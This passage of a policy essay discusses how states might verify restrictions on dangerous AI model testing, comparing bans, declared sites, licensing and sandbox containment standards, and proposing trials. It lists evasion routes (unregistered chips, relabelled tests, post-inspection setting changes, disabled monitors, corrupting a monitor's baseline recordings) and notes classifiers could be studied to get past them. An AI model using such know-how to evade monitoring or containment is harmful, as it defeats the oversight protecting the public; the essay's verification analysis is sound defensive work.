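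People with this kind of access could learn which tests a company runs, whether its sandboxes match its written rules, and whether staff ignore alarms. Outside evaluators with only a few days would find this much harder. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate one of Anthropic's models in 2025.

But the companies chose these assessors and agreed on the terms with them. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal powers, and a bank can't choose a different regulator if it dislikes the findings. A foreign government would have even less reason to accept an American nonprofit's report as proof that an American company had complied.

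More access also exposes more secrets. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and design. Someone who can study its safety classifiers may learn how to get past them, and an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as escorts, temporary accounts and reading rooms for sensitive documents.

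States have accepted intrusive inspection in some cases and rejected it in others. Under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could stay permanently at certain sites and check every vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item. The United States rejected a proposed system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared the system would expose companies' secrets. AI is more like biology in this respect, since most of the sensitive information belongs to private firms.

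### Four rules compared

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work took place as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether the known sites did any other work, and whether there are hidden sites. The overall verification is only as reliable as the weakest of these checks. Some restrictions on testing would require all four, while others could be useful with only the easier ones.

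| Rule | Evidence of a breach | Likely evasion | What an inspector would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests of a given kind anywhere | A transcript, an informant, or an attack that the test produced | Use a few unregistered chips, or call the test ordinary security work | Potentially every use of every model, including customers' data |
| Tests only at declared sites | Test tasks, transcripts or unprotected weights at another site | Run the test elsewhere as ordinary inference | The testing sites in detail, and samples of work from all others |
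| Tests only by licensed bodies | Accounts, contracts or staff that connect an unlicensed group to a test | Call the test debugging, or pay a licensed body to lend its name | Who tests which models, and the terms of access |
| Containment standards at declared sites | An open connection, a disabled monitor or unexpected traffic | Change the settings after an inspection, or test at an undeclared site | Network layouts and security weaknesses, but not necessarily weights or results |

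A complete ban would be the hardest to verify, since an inspector would have to show that nobody had asked any model to do a certain kind of task. No existing method comes close to showing this. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes what states might do if they did not trust the monitoring of chips. They could demand to see everything that ran on the chips, or switch the chips off and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. The second option would end most of the economic benefit of AI, which is a great deal to give up to prevent some tests.

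Limiting tests to declared sites leaves almost the same problem, because inspectors would still have to check that nobody was testing elsewhere. It could make inspection somewhat easier, though, if governments also required developers to keep dangerous test materials and versions of models without safeguards at those sites. Finding either somewhere else would then be a breach in itself, and an inspector can search for a particular file more easily than for a type of conversation. However, both could be recreated elsewhere, since a developer can remove a model's safeguards with further training and anyone can write a new set of hacking tasks.

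A licensing requirement would be fairly easy to enforce on outside testers, who need a developer's permission to use an unreleased model. The developer's account records would show who had access and when. The requirement would be much harder to enforce on developers, since their programmers use models for security work every day, and nearly impossible to enforce on people who download public weights and run them at home. A licensing authority could avoid some of these problems by licensing all the large developers and making them log their tests, but it would then depend mostly on their honesty.

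Containment standards are the most promising of the four. An inspector can look at a network connection, try to send data through it, and check that the monitor raises an alarm, all without judging whether a task counts as dangerous. The inspector could also leave test traffic running after the visit to reveal later changes in the settings. These checks would not detect tests at undeclared sites, but most of the known harm in 2026 came from testers who had no wish to hide their work and would probably have declared it. A rule that inspectors can check only at declared sites would still do a lot of good with careless testers, but much less between rival states that suspect each other of deliberate cheating.

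Secrets would also be easier to protect, because an inspector who checks a sandbox doesn't need the model's weights or the solutions to its tasks. A network diagram could still help an attacker, so the operator might require inspectors to read it on site and leave their devices outside.

### What a trial would have to show

States do not yet have much evidence on which to base a decision. Most of the experiments on power use involved a single chip or a simulation, and they were designed to detect training rather than tests. The experiments on repeating calculations showed that an inspector can check a declared result, but they did not show that an inspector can tell whether the operator has declared everything. A trial would have to combine these methods at a working data centre before anyone relied on them to verify a restriction on tests.

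In a useful trial, the operator would hide forbidden tests among ordinary work at times the inspectors didn't know, and keep a sealed record to compare with the inspectors' findings afterwards. The organisers would decide beforehand how small a test the inspectors should be able to find. If the inspectors caught 59 out of 59 hidden tests, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was at least 95%. They would need a separate set of trials for each size of test, since finding a test of 8,980 attempts would be little evidence that the inspectors could find a test of five.

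Tests of the monitor should also let the operator adapt. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to defeat the monitor, but did show that the recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm level are easy to corrupt. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples in those recordings, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and raised no false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to guard the recordings and regularly run a known violation to check that the alarm still worked.

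False alarms could make the system unworkable at a larger scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip, which is too little data for a reliable rate. If that rate held and each chip had its own monitor, a site with 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The trial would have to measure how many alarms inspectors could investigate and how much private information they saw while investigating them.

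A trial of containment standards could begin much sooner. The organisers would plant faults, such as an open connection, a disabled monitor or a working password for an outside service, and count how many the inspectors found. The trial would need no new chips or treaty, and could run at a company that already has embedded assessors. It should last for months and include unannounced changes, because a sandbox that passes an inspection may have a fault a week later.

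Another team should try to steal secrets through the inspectors' equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with published designs, which both sides can examine and randomly select to take apart. A successful trial inside one company would not show whether rival governments could trust the results. American and Chinese inspectors would eventually have to work at each other's sites, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988, with equipment that neither side could use for spying.
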